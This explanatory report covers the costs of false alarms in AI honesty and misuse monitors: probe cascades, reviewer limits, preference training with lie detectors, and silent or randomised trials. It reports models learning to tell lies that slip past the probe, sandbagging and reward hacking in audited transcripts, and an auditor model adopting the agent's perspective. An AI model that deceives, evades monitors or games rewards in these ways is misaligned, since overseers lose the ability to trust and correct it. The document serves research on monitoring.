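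One layer of monitoring would not be enough for the tens of millions of runs that OpenAI's coding agents complete in a few months. If a probe with a false positive rate of 1% per run monitored 20 million runs, it would raise about 200,000 false alarms. AI News reported about 1,000 moderate alerts. To leave people with no more than that, later layers would have to dismiss at least 99.5% of the false alarms.

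But later layers can't catch a lie that the first layer has let through. In the serial example, the first monitor misses 22 lies among about 8,760 unflagged runs. Sending a random 5% of those runs to the second check would add about 440 checks and include only one of the missed lies on average. Random sampling therefore catches few lies, but over many weeks it can show how many the first layer misses. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has red-teamers try to defeat the monitors.

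Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both described cascades, in which a probe that uses little computing power runs on all traffic and a language model examines only what the probe passes on. Anthropic's version, Constitutional Classifiers++, passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage that combines the probe's score with a classifier's. It refuses 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous system, and uses about a fortieth of the computing power needed to run the full classifier on everything. Google DeepMind found that using a probe to pass 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using Gemini 2.5 Flash alone.

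Both systems target misuse, such as a user seeking help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. The evidence of misuse is mostly in the text, whereas a lie also depends on what the model believes, so these systems' error rates don't apply to honesty monitors. The usual response to an alarm is to refuse, so a false alarm leaves the user without an answer but doesn't produce a false one. The attacker is also the user, so these results don't show how well a cascade would work if the model had learned to evade the probe.

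Google DeepMind found that simple probes that average their scores over the whole text missed 99% of attacks in long inputs, because a short harmful passage hardly moved the average. A probe that looked for the most suspicious stretch of text missed only 3%. This probably matters for honesty too, because the Apollo-style probe also averages over tokens, so one false sentence in an agent's long report might not raise its score enough to trigger the second check.

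### How many alarms can people review?

The last check is often done by a person, who can read only a limited number of transcripts. Some investigators already rely on AI for most of the reading. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR used AI agents to analyse them and spent roughly $400,000 on the models, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, an operator has to take the cost of a second check into account.

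METR also warned that its AI analysts were often unreliable. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. A judge model that does this in a second check will tend to clear the most convincing lies, even when a probe was right to flag them.

Hall and Thompson measured how reliable such auditors are by giving several models transcripts from a METR dataset in which people had labelled the misbehaviour. At a 5% false positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging came from models instructed to sabotage the task, and the researchers had edited those instructions out of the reasoning. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts, so an operator should test whether a model will label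 transcripts before relying on it as an auditor.

Hall and Thompson conclude that catching more misbehaviour means sorting through more false alarms. They consider the models they tested very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not good enough when it is important to catch nearly every case. If 200 of 10,000 runs contained misbehaviour, an auditor with their sandbagging figures (a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%) would flag 160 of them and 490 innocent runs. If only 10 runs did, it would flag 8 of them and about 500 innocent ones.

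The same auditor would be more useful as a second check. If these rates held for lies and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, it would reduce the 1,240 alarms in the serial example to about 195, of which 142 would be lies. Both assumptions are optimistic, because sandbagging and lying are different behaviours and the first monitor's false alarms may be unusually hard for the auditor to dismiss.

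When reviewers have a fixed amount of time, the threshold follows from it. If they can read R of every N outputs, the operator should set the threshold so that

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = R/N

The table does this for 10,000 outputs at 2% prevalence, with the first monitor (AUROC 0.96) sending its alarms straight to human reviewers. The reviewers again correct 90% of the lies they see and never damage an honest answer.

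| Reviews available | FPR | TPR | Lies corrected | Chance of a lie at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.06% | 22% | 40 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.26% | 37% | 67 | 49% |
| 300 | 1.7% | 64% | 116 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 8.4% | 86% | 156 | 3% |

The last column shows what reviewers miss because of the limit. With 100 reviews, they never see an output that has a 40% chance of being a lie, although it would be well worth reading. Raising the limit from 100 reviews to 300 takes about four extra reviews per additional lie corrected, and raising it from 300 to 1,000 takes about 17. An operator can use the table to decide whether to hire more reviewers.

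Ignoring the limit on reviewers' time is much worse than setting a strict threshold. Suppose the operator leaves the first monitor at the Youden point and the reviewers have time for only 300 of its 1,240 alarms. If they pick these at random, they will see about 43 lies and correct 39 of them. If they read the 300 highest-scoring outputs instead, they will correct 116. The same problem develops gradually when traffic grows but the threshold and the number of reviewers stay fixed, because the number of alarms rises.

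A second monitor lets the same reviewers catch more lies. In the serial example, it leaves 266 alarms, of which 160 are lies, and reviewers correct 144 of them with fewer than 300 reviews. This result also depends on the two monitors making independent errors. If the second monitor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, it would pass on about 690 outputs, more than twice as many as these reviewers could read.

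## What do false alarms do when the monitor's verdicts are used in training?

If a developer uses the monitor's verdicts to train the model, a false alarm becomes part of the data that shapes every later answer, whereas in deployment it affects only one. How much harm it does in training depends mainly on what the developer does with flagged answers.

In preference learning, labellers (people or AI models) compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the labellers fail to recognise a lie and prefer it to the truth, this process rewards lying.

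### Two ways to treat a flagged answer

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors), a method in which an activation probe scores each answer before anyone labels it. Answers below the threshold go to a cheap labeller who is easily fooled, and flagged answers go to an expensive one who can recognise a lie. In a talk on the method, *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy (2025) estimates that checking one coding agent's transcript in detail could cost thousands of dollars, so a developer can't check every transcript this way.

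SOLiD-Defer, a variant of SOLiD, avoids paying for the expensive labeller by penalising every flagged answer. The two methods differ only when the monitor flags an honest answer. Under SOLiD, the expensive labeller correctly labels the answer as honest, so the developer pays for an unnecessary review. SOLiD-Defer penalises the answer as if it were a detected lie.

The researchers simulated the labellers by giving each kind of answer a fixed reward.

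| Answer | Reward under SOLiD | Reward under SOLiD-Defer |
|---|---|---|
| Lie, not flagged | 2 | 2 |
| Honest, not flagged | 1 | 1 |
| Honest, flagged | 1 | −1 |
| Lie, flagged | −1 | −1 |

The chance that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B depends on their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

An unflagged lie beats an unflagged honest answer 73% of the time. A flagged lie beats an unflagged honest answer 12% of the time (the 2025 paper says 5%, but its rewards imply 12%). Under SOLiD-Defer, a flagged honest answer beats a flagged lie only half the time and loses to an unflagged lie 95% of the time.

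### Honest or merely undetected

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 simulated conversations, each with one honest answer and one deceptive answer. In one conversation, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks the app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently.

Researchers used 5% of the data to train a probe on Llama-3.1-8B and set its threshold. The probe then helped label most of the remaining data, and the researchers trained models on those labels. The probe could influence the models only through the labels. GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers to new questions were deceptive.

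The researchers mostly used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those that the reward model scores highest. The results depended heavily on the probe's TPR. One model trained with a TPR of 95% lied in 8% of 100 test conversations, while another trained with a TPR of 57% lied in 93%. Llama had lied about 22% of the time before this training, so training with the weaker probe made it much less honest.

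Nearly all of the second model's lies scored below the threshold used in training. Many still scored higher than typical honest answers, so a lower threshold could have caught some of them, but with more false alarms.

The training method also mattered. DPO, an alternative to GRPO, trains the model directly on the existing pairs of answers, without a reward model or new answers from the model itself. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic true positive rates. Cundy and Gleave think this is because a model that doesn't try out its own answers gets little feedback about which lies escape the probe.

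The last factor was regularisation, a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. At a TPR of about 70%, a strong penalty brought the deception rate close to zero, but when the penalty was very weak, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At a TPR of about 90%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

A more accurate reward model can encourage more lying, because it learns better which lies the labellers accept. When the researchers trained one on the exact rewards instead of the labellers' noisy choices, the probe needed a higher TPR to produce an honest model.

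### Why training can need a looser threshold

In deployment, the best threshold depends on prevalence and on how much damage the intervention does. In training, a missed lie does further harm because the model gets a reward for it and becomes more likely to tell similar lies, which is a reason to set the threshold for a high TPR.

With the rewards above, lying earns an average of 2 − 3 × TPR under SOLiD, and honesty always earns 1. If the model couldn't learn which lies the probe misses, honesty would earn more at any TPR above one third. The model trained at a TPR of 57% lied almost all the time because it did learn this.

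Cundy and Gleave's probe had a TPR of about 68% at an FPR of 0.1%. Such a low FPR might be very attractive for steering, but in training, the low TPR led GRPO to produce mostly deceptive models. At an FPR of 1%, the TPR rose to about 91%, which was high enough for GRPO to produce mostly honest models. Raising the TPR above 99% required an FPR of more than 10%.

Cundy and Gleave note that in plain SOLiD a false alarm only adds the cost of an unnecessary label. A developer who can afford the extra labels therefore has no reason to stop lowering the threshold. This is somewhat artificial, because the simulated expensive labeller never penalises an honest answer for having been flagged, and a real one sometimes would.

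Under SOLiD-Defer, there is a reason to stop. Suppose a developer uses the monitor from the earlier examples (AUROC 0.96) to label 1,000 comparisons, each between an honest answer and a lie. The table uses the rewards above and assumes the monitor's errors on the two answers are independent.

| FPR | TPR | Honest answers flagged | Lie preferred under SOLiD | Lie preferred under SOLiD-Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
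| 0.6% | 48% | 6 | 437 | 439 |
| 14% | 92% | 140 | 168 | 220 |
| 50% | 99% | 500 | 125 | 315 |

The first row shows the best threshold for steering at 2% prevalence when repairs and corruptions count equally. Using this threshold in training would label the lie as the better answer in almost half of the comparisons. Under SOLiD, lowering the threshold until the FPR reaches 14% removes more than half of these bad labels but adds 140 unnecessary reviews. Under SOLiD-Defer, the same change cuts the total number of bad labels by exactly half, because false alarms add about 50 new ones.

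Lowering the threshold further continues to help SOLiD a little. But under SOLiD-Defer, the number of bad labels rises again, because the monitor has few lies left to catch and many more honest answers to penalise. The best FPR for SOLiD-Defer in this example is about 14%, more than twenty times the best FPR for steering.

That result depends on every comparison containing a lie, as in DolusChat. In ordinary preference data, most comparisons would pair two honest answers, one more useful than the other. At an FPR of 14%, the monitor would flag exactly one answer in about 24% of these comparisons, and SOLiD-Defer would then prefer the unflagged answer 88% of the time, even if it was less useful. At an FPR of 1%, the monitor would flag exactly one answer in only 2% of them. If lies are rare in the training data, SOLiD-Defer therefore needs a much stricter threshold, as steering does.

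### What false alarms cost under SOLiD

The developer needs expensive labels twice, first to find enough lies to train the probe and then to review the answers it flags. If p is the prevalence of lies, n the number of lies needed to train the probe and N the number of answers to label, then on average

expensive labels = n/p + N × [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

In a setup like DolusChat's, half of 120,000 answers are lies. A probe with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 48,000 lies and 600 honest answers. SOLiD-Defer would avoid the reviews of all 48,600 flagged answers, nearly all of which are lies.

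When lies are rarer, finding lies to train the probe on can cost more than the false alarms. The table compares a probe trained on 3,000 lies with one trained on 300, which has five times the false positive rate. Cundy and Gleave calculated the totals for a 10% lie rate, and the row for a 2% lie rate applies their formula.

| Prevalence | Probe trained on 3,000 lies (FPR 1%) | Probe trained on 300 lies (FPR 5%) |
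|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40,680 expensive labels | 18,000 |
| 2% | about 153,000 | 22,800 |

At 2% prevalence, the better probe would require more of the expensive labels than there are answers, so the developer might as well have the expensive labeller check every answer. The worse probe is much cheaper overall, although about three quarters of its alarms would be false.

Using the probe to select answers for labeling also works better than selecting them at random. At 10% prevalence, labeling 18,000 random answers would cover 15% of the total, and lying would still earn an average reward of 1.55, compared with 1 for honesty. Selecting the answers with the worse probe would reduce the average reward for lying to −0.4.

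### What changed with larger models

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* repeated the experiment on five Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion. For each model, the researchers trained a probe and set thresholds to give true positive rates from 60% to 99%. They also adjusted the regularisation so that every model moved about equally far from its starting point, because the same penalty can affect models of different sizes differently.

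At a TPR of 99%, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The Qwen models showed a similar trend at TPRs of 90% and 99%, but no clear one at 70% or below. The probes also worked better on larger models. At a TPR of 90%, the FPR on honest answers held out from the finetuning data was below 3% for all models with more than 1 billion parameters.

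Scale could instead have increased deception, because at TPRs of 80% or less, larger reward models more reliably gave undetected lies higher scores than honest answers. But larger models also lied less before reinforcement learning began, and regularisation kept them close to that starting point. A statistical analysis suggested that both factors had about the same influence on the final deception rate.

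The fall to 14% doesn't necessarily mean that the largest model lied that much less. The researchers count a lie as undetected if it scores below a fixed threshold of 0.999, so the rate can also fall because more lies become detectable. They also had enough computing power for only a few experiments on the largest model.

The two studies' deception rates are not directly comparable either, because the later study gave GPT-4o stricter instructions that also counted misleading omissions. For one model trained at a TPR of 70%, the deception rate was 57.5% under the old instructions and 74% under the new ones. A person reviewed the 33 cases where the verdicts differed and agreed with the new verdict in 28. A developer who counts only outright false statements could therefore mistake a model that has learned to mislead by omission for an honest one.

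The false positive rate rose sharply when the probe's training data didn't match the data it had to label. According to the researchers' summary of *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, probes trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers and 1.9% of honest Qwen answers at a true positive rate of 90%. Probes trained on the MASK honesty benchmark flagged 3.7% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. A similar problem arose when the researchers trained a probe on other models' answers. At high true positive rates, it flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own honest answers.

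The mismatched probes led to about as much undetected deception as the matched ones, so their main effect under SOLiD was much higher review costs. The researchers advise developers to collect varied, representative training data for the probe before scaling up, and to train the probe on the model's own answers if the model will learn from them.

A probe with a TPR of 99% may still miss the lies that matter most. Two of this study's probes caught only 9% and 2% of unprompted lies. If the TPR in training were 9%, lying would earn an average reward of 1.73, compared with 1 for honesty. The researchers don't take these low detection rates as strong evidence that the probes are broken, because many of the missed lies were subtle, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the honest answer did.

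### How much harm does a wrong label do?

Cundy and Gleave's first results with SOLiD-Defer suggested that false alarms could increase deception. The deception rate fell as the true positive rate (TPR) rose towards 90%, then rose again between 90% and 100%, where false alarms became common. Cundy and Gleave suggest that penalising honest answers may teach the reward model what the probe reacts to. But this was a preliminary test, and one model trained at a TPR of 95% was especially deceptive.

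The later study did not find this increase. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the FPR was only 10.3% even at a TPR of 100%, so SOLiD-Defer mislabelled few honest answers. The researchers then tried a probe trained on MASK, whose FPR reached about 50%, and SOLiD-Defer still produced no more undetected deception than SOLiD. They suggest that clearly honest answers may still have received higher rewards than ambiguous ones, but they didn't test this.

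The worked example suggests a simpler reason. At an FPR of 50%, SOLiD-Defer still labels the honest answer as preferred in 685 of 1,000 comparisons, so the labels are noisy but favour honesty on average. The strict threshold in the first row does worse, despite producing hardly any false alarms.

Research on training with unreliable graders supports this. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a simplified version of GRPO in which a grader marks answers as good or bad and makes random mistakes. For an honesty monitor that rewards every unflagged answer equally, an honest answer earns the reward with probability 1 − FPR and a lie with probability 1 − TPR. The training signal is proportional to the difference:

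J = TPR − FPR

Training improves the model when J is positive, with errors only slowing the improvement, and makes it worse when J is negative. The researchers found the same turning point when they trained a small Qwen model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards. SOLiD needs more than a positive J, because its cheap labeller gives higher rewards to undetected lies.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) separately varied how often a unit-test grader rejected good programs and accepted bad ones. When both error rates were 5%, the best average test score during training was 0.892. Rejecting half the good programs, the equivalent of a 50% FPR for an honesty monitor, gave 0.896. Accepting half the bad ones instead gave 0.878, and doing both gave 0.781. Most of these results come from single training runs, and the paper warns that they don't show which kind of error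 is generally worse.

The mistakes in these experiments were random, whereas an honesty monitor's false alarms often have a pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error but not a random one. In an extreme test, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used a grader that rejected every answer written in English, including correct ones. A Qwen model's accuracy recovered only after the model learned to answer in Chinese, a change that nobody wanted.

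If a developer used SOLiD-Defer with a probe that confuses disobedience with lying, like some that von Klinski and colleagues tested, training would often penalise honest disclosures made against orders. Training meant to make the model more honest could then make it less likely to make them.

Reward models can perpetuate a monitor's false alarms. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that reward models tend to memorise mistakes in their training data, and estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences, are wrong or unreliable. These errors are more common on complex or ambiguous questions. Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes, but if a monitor keeps flagging the same kind of honest answer, more labels only give the reward model more examples of the same mistake.

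The deception rate might not reveal this damage. Cundy and Gleave point out that if SOLiD-Defer caught every lie but had a high FPR, the model would do best by telling the truth in ways that don't trigger the probe. That is harmless if the model only changes its wording, but if it starts avoiding certain questions, GPT-4o would probably classify its refusals as ambiguous, not deceptive. In the later study's setting, false alarms at a 50% FPR didn't add undetected lies, but the study didn't measure how training affected the models' broader abilities, so they may have become less useful.

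## How can an operator check that the monitor does more good than harm?

Once a system has steered, blocked or rewritten an output, nobody can see what the model would otherwise have said. If the delivered answer is honest, the intervention may have corrected a lie or made no difference. If the answer is false, the intervention may have failed to correct a lie or made an honest answer false. An operator who judges a monitor by the answers users receive can therefore badly misjudge its accuracy.

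Hospitals have the same problem. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated doctors acting on a model's warnings. When treatment prevented the predicted harm, the warning counted as a mistake, so the model appeared less accurate the more harm its warnings prevented. Conversely, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proved that a harmful treatment policy can make a model's predictions look more accurate by bringing about the predicted outcome.

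Both errors appear when we apply the download experiment's rates at two prevalences. The apparent figures are those an operator would calculate from the runs' final outcomes after steering.

| Deceptive runs before steering | Deceptive runs after steering | Real TPR | Apparent TPR | Real PPV | Apparent PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 86% | 75% | 82% | 38% |
| 2% | 6% | 86% | 96% | 8% | 28% |

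In the first row, steering nearly halves deception, and the detector looks worse than it is. In the second, steering triples deception, and the detector looks better than it is because many of the "lies" it appears to have caught were honest runs until steering made them deceptive.

### Running the monitor silently

The safest way to measure a monitor is to let it score live traffic while the software delivers every answer unchanged. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* calls this silent evaluation. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) says the review found no clear guidelines and large differences in how hospitals run such trials, so operators have no standard procedure to copy.

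Because the outputs are unaltered, reviewers can label a sample of them to measure the PPV, prevalence and FPR on real traffic. The measured FPR may differ from the intended one. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), agent monitor thresholds set for a 10% FPR produced FPRs between 18.7% and 20.0% on test data. For another set of tasks, the researchers had only 23 independent negative examples for calibration, which they concluded were too few to certify even a 10% limit.

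*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a silent trial of software that checks a working AI system's output for plausible but false content. On its first run, the software wrongly flagged a repeated star-rating field as meaningless filler. About ten sources used that field, so the false alarm would have recurred daily. Wu corrected the rule, and the trial then ran for 26 days without an alarm.

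Before reading the data from those 26 days, Wu wrote down the conditions for switching the software on. It could have no recurring false alarm left uncorrected, it had to use almost no computing on days without alarms, and it had to have either caught a real problem or raised no alarms at all. Setting conditions in advance makes it harder for developers to talk themselves into using a monitor they built.

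After the switch, the software raised no alarms in 12 days, so Wu reports its precision (the PPV, or the share of alarms that are correct) as undefined. Twelve days without an alarm are also weak evidence about future alarms, since a monitor that raised one on a fifth of days would have about a 7% chance of raising none for that long. The software may have missed problems during that time. In earlier tests, its fixed rules had caught all six examples of known problems but none of four new kinds.

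Wu also found that the setting meant to activate the software never reached it. After this was fixed, the software's verdicts arrived too late on the first day to change the quality scores. An operator should therefore send some known lies through a test copy of the complete system and confirm that each alarm triggers the intervention.

Silent running can't measure the repair rate or the corruption rate, because the system never intervenes.

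### Withholding the intervention at random

To measure the effect of intervening, the operator can have the software choose at random which flagged outputs to steer and which to leave alone. Reviewers then label both groups without knowing which is which. If a repair and a corruption count equally,

net gain per alarm = share of bad outputs when steering is withheld − share of bad outputs when it is applied

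where a bad output is a dishonest or unusable one. A negative result means that steering does more harm than good.

Suppose the monitor has a TPR of 56% and an FPR of 1%, and 2% of outputs are lies. About 53% of flagged outputs would then be lies before any steering. With the repair and corruption rates from the download experiment, steering would reduce the share of bad outputs among those flagged to about 36%. A trial comparing steered and unsteered outputs would need roughly 130 alarms in each group, or about 12,000 outputs in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If the real difference were only 3 percentage points, each group would need more than 4,000 alarms.

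The operator can also compare the groups separately for high, medium and low scores. The best threshold for steering is the score where the net gain reaches zero. This method doesn't assume that the corruption rate is the same at every score.

Kidney alerts show why random assignment matters. Software can alert a doctor when a blood test suggests that a hospital patient's kidneys are failing. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier studies without random assignment, seven of which reported better outcomes for patients. The three randomised trials found less benefit and possibly some harm.

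*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested alerts on 6,030 patients. According to the NHS's summary, 21.3% of patients in the alert group died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of those without alerts. Physician's Weekly reports that at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% without.

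The difference at those two hospitals could be partly chance, and nobody has established a cause. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies and found no reduction in deaths with alerts. Kidney injury progressed less often, but dialysis was more common. An alert that only informs a doctor can still change treatment, so an operator shouldn't assume that labels and human review are harmless without testing them.

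For a chatbot, the software can often generate both a steered and an unsteered answer and show the user only one, which avoids the need to withhold anything. Comparing the pairs gives the repair and corruption rates directly, as in the download experiment. This is harder with an agent that acts on the outside world, because two versions of it can't both send the same email. Random withholding is then the most direct test, unless the operator can simulate the task.

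### When withholding is too dangerous

Ansari and colleagues point out an ethical problem with withholding predictions at random. Once doctors rely on a tool, patients whose doctors don't receive its output may get worse care. This objection is weaker when a monitor is new, because nobody yet knows whether people are better off with it or without it. The best time for a trial is therefore at launch.

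Withholding steering is too dangerous if one missed lie could do serious or irreversible harm, such as hiding that an agent has switched off a safety check. In that case, the operator can compare steering with human review instead of with no intervention, or run the comparison in a simulation. For less dangerous tasks, the operator could withhold steering only when scores are near the threshold, where its value is most doubtful. The most suspicious outputs would still always be steered.

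Ansari and colleagues propose a statistical alternative that estimates how treatment affects patients, then uses the estimate to work out what would have happened without the alerts. In their simulations, this recovered the model's true accuracy. But the method assumes that the data include everything that influences both treatment and outcome, which nobody can check. An operator who can rerun an AI model with and without steering doesn't need that assumption.

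### Triggering false alarms on purpose

Honest outputs that trigger an alarm may be too rare for the operator to estimate precisely how often the intervention corrupts them. The operator can get more data by applying the intervention to random honest outputs in a test environment.

*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* used this method on models that listen and speak at the same time, which often miss the first words when a user interrupts. Adding a steering vector at the start of the interruption raised one model's share of correct answers from 28% to 45%. To imitate a faulty interruption detector, the researchers also added the vector at random wrong moments, which caused the gradual loss of quality described earlier.

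The researchers conclude that their method tolerates occasional false triggers, but honesty steering may not. Their vector fades out over about a quarter of a second, whereas steering in the download experiment lasted for the rest of the run. Testing several false-alarm rates, as they did, is still a good idea, because an agent may recover from one interruption but not from five.

The test of an honesty monitor should include tasks that the agent can complete, which the download experiment did not. If the agent downloads a file successfully and is then steered, the operator can check whether it wrongly reports a failure.

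Measuring a corruption rate near 27% to within 5 percentage points takes about 300 honest outputs. But random honest outputs may be harder or easier to corrupt than those the monitor flags by mistake, so the operator should also test steering on the false alarms found during silent running. If the two rates differ, the operator should set the threshold using the rate measured on the false alarms.

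### Checking the outputs that the monitor passes

Reviewers tend to spend most of their time on flagged outputs. If they check nothing else, every lie they find is one the monitor flagged, so its true positive rate (TPR) appears to be 100%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It occurs in cancer screening because doctors rarely biopsy someone whose test was normal.

The remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged outputs and scale up the result, a method Begg and Greenes published in 1983. The table applies it to 10,000 outputs, using the same monitor and prevalence as the withholding example.

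| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 210 | 9,790 |
| Outputs checked | 210 | 1,000 |
| Lies found | 112 | 9 |
| Lies as a share of outputs checked | 53% | 0.9% |
| Estimated lies in the whole group | 112 | 88 |

Using only the lies that reviewers found, the TPR would be 112 out of 121, or 93%. The corrected TPR is 112 out of 200, or 56%. The general formula is

TPR = F × a / (F × a + U × b)

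where F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs, and a and b are the shares of lies among those checked in each group.

The correction depends heavily on the few lies the audit finds. Finding 9 lies in 1,000 outputs is consistent with a true TPR from about 40% to 74%. If reviewers checked only 100 unflagged outputs, they would have a 40% chance of finding no lies, in which case the "corrected" TPR would be 100%. Finding one lie would lower it to 53%, and finding two would lower it to 36%.

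Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found this problem in published research. One study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected TPR of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. In simulations of 5,000 people, of whom 10% had their diagnosis checked, the corrected AUROC typically ranged from 0.58 to 0.86 when the true value was 0.75. Cronin and Vickers suggest planning to randomly check enough people with negative tests to find a reasonable number of missed cases. Checking a patient can mean an unnecessary biopsy, whereas auditing a stored answer takes a reviewer's time but doesn't harm the answer.

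The PPV doesn't need this correction if reviewers check all flagged outputs or a random sample of them. But *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that predictive values also become biased when people use other information to decide whom to check. If reviewers pick the flagged outputs that look most suspicious, the PPV will probably be too high.

Auditors also can't count lies that they fail to recognise. If the monitor missed most of these lies too, even the corrected TPR is too high.

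### How uncertain is the break-even prevalence?

An operator needs the break-even prevalence as a range, because each rate used to calculate it comes from a limited number of runs. For the detector and steering in the download experiment, the best estimate was 9.7%, with repairs and corruptions counted equally. The table varies one rate at a time within its 95% confidence interval.

| Rate | Measured | 95% interval | Break-even prevalence |
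|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption rate | 13 of 48 | 17–41% | 6–14% |
| FPR | 48 of 250 | 15–25% | 8–12% |
| Repair rate | 121 of 216 | 49–63% | 9–11% |
| TPR | 216 of 250 | 82–90% | 9–10% |

If all four rates vary together, the range is about 6% to 16%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the corruption rate, so further tests would help most by measuring that rate more precisely. If 300 flagged honest runs showed the same corruption rate, uncertainty in that rate alone would give a range of only about 8% to 11%.

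The operator can sometimes decide despite the uncertainty. Across the whole range, steering at this threshold does net harm if 2% of an agent's runs are deceptive and net good if 30% are. If about 10% are, the operator can't yet tell and should keep the monitor silent while collecting more data.

These intervals account only for chance variation. Li and colleagues tested one model family in a controlled setting, and the rates for another model or other tasks could be well outside them.

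### What if nobody can put a price on a false answer?

One objection to this approach is that nobody knows how much harm a lie does, or how much worse it is to corrupt an honest answer than to leave a lie uncorrected. Any weights the operator gives these harms may make the result look more exact than it is.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) shows how much can depend on the assumptions. It chose the threshold for a monitor of customer-service drafts by assuming that 2% of drafts contain errors, each missed error costs $50, and each false alarm costs $0.42 for a senior colleague to read the correct draft. The best threshold cut the expected cost by 99.1%. If the system instead steered every flagged draft, corrupting 27% of the correct ones, and a corrupted draft cost as much as a missed error, each false alarm would cost $13.50 on average, about 32 times as much.

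The operator can decide without knowing exactly how bad corrupting an honest answer is compared with failing to repair a lie. They only need to know the range of ratios between these two harms over which the decision stays the same. The next table gives the largest ratio at which steering still does more good than harm, for the monitor with a TPR of 56% and an FPR of 1%. A ratio of 2 means that corrupting one honest answer is as bad as failing to repair two lies.

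| Prevalence | Corruption rate 17% | Corruption rate 27% | Corruption rate 41% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2% | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 9.7 | 6.1 | 4.0 |

At 2% prevalence, people who think a corrupted answer is 0.5 to 1.5 times as bad as an unrepaired lie can agree to steer at this threshold. People who think it is at least four times as bad should refuse to steer. If they think it is between about 1.6 and 3.8 times as bad, the decision depends on the true corruption rate, so measuring that rate better would help more than further argument about how bad a corrupted answer is.

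Even with the lowest corruption rate, steering at 0.5% prevalence is justified only for someone who thinks a corrupted answer is less bad than an unrepaired lie. The operator should publish the range of ratios along with the decision. The operator should also choose the acceptable range before seeing the results, for the same reason that Wu fixed the switching conditions in advance.

### When to recalibrate

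A new version of the model should always trigger recalibration. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds for probes that detect harmful prompts, then updated the underlying models without changing the probes or thresholds. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. An update that raises every score equally can increase false positives while leaving the AUROC unchanged.

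If 2% of outputs were lies and an honesty monitor's false positive rate rose this much, steering would corrupt about 400 honest answers per 10,000 outputs instead of about 27. Even if the monitor caught all 200 lies, steering would repair only 112 of them.

An update can also make a monitor flag too little. In one of the 18 comparisons, the FPR fell by about 95%, and the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%. Eight of the ten large increases came from the first nine comparisons, in most of which the update turned a basic text predictor into a chat model. The other nine mostly involved updates to models already trained for chat, and only three of them had a large change in either direction. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the type of update may not be the reason.

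Shire and Kim tested a check that needs no new labels. It scores stored harmless prompts with the updated model and estimates the new FPR from the average and spread of the scores. Across several layers of the models, it detected 92% of the cases where the FPR had at least doubled or halved, and correctly reported no such change in 90% of the rest. A check based on the AUROC detected only 2%. Setting a new threshold from the stored prompts returned the FPR to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons of the first group.

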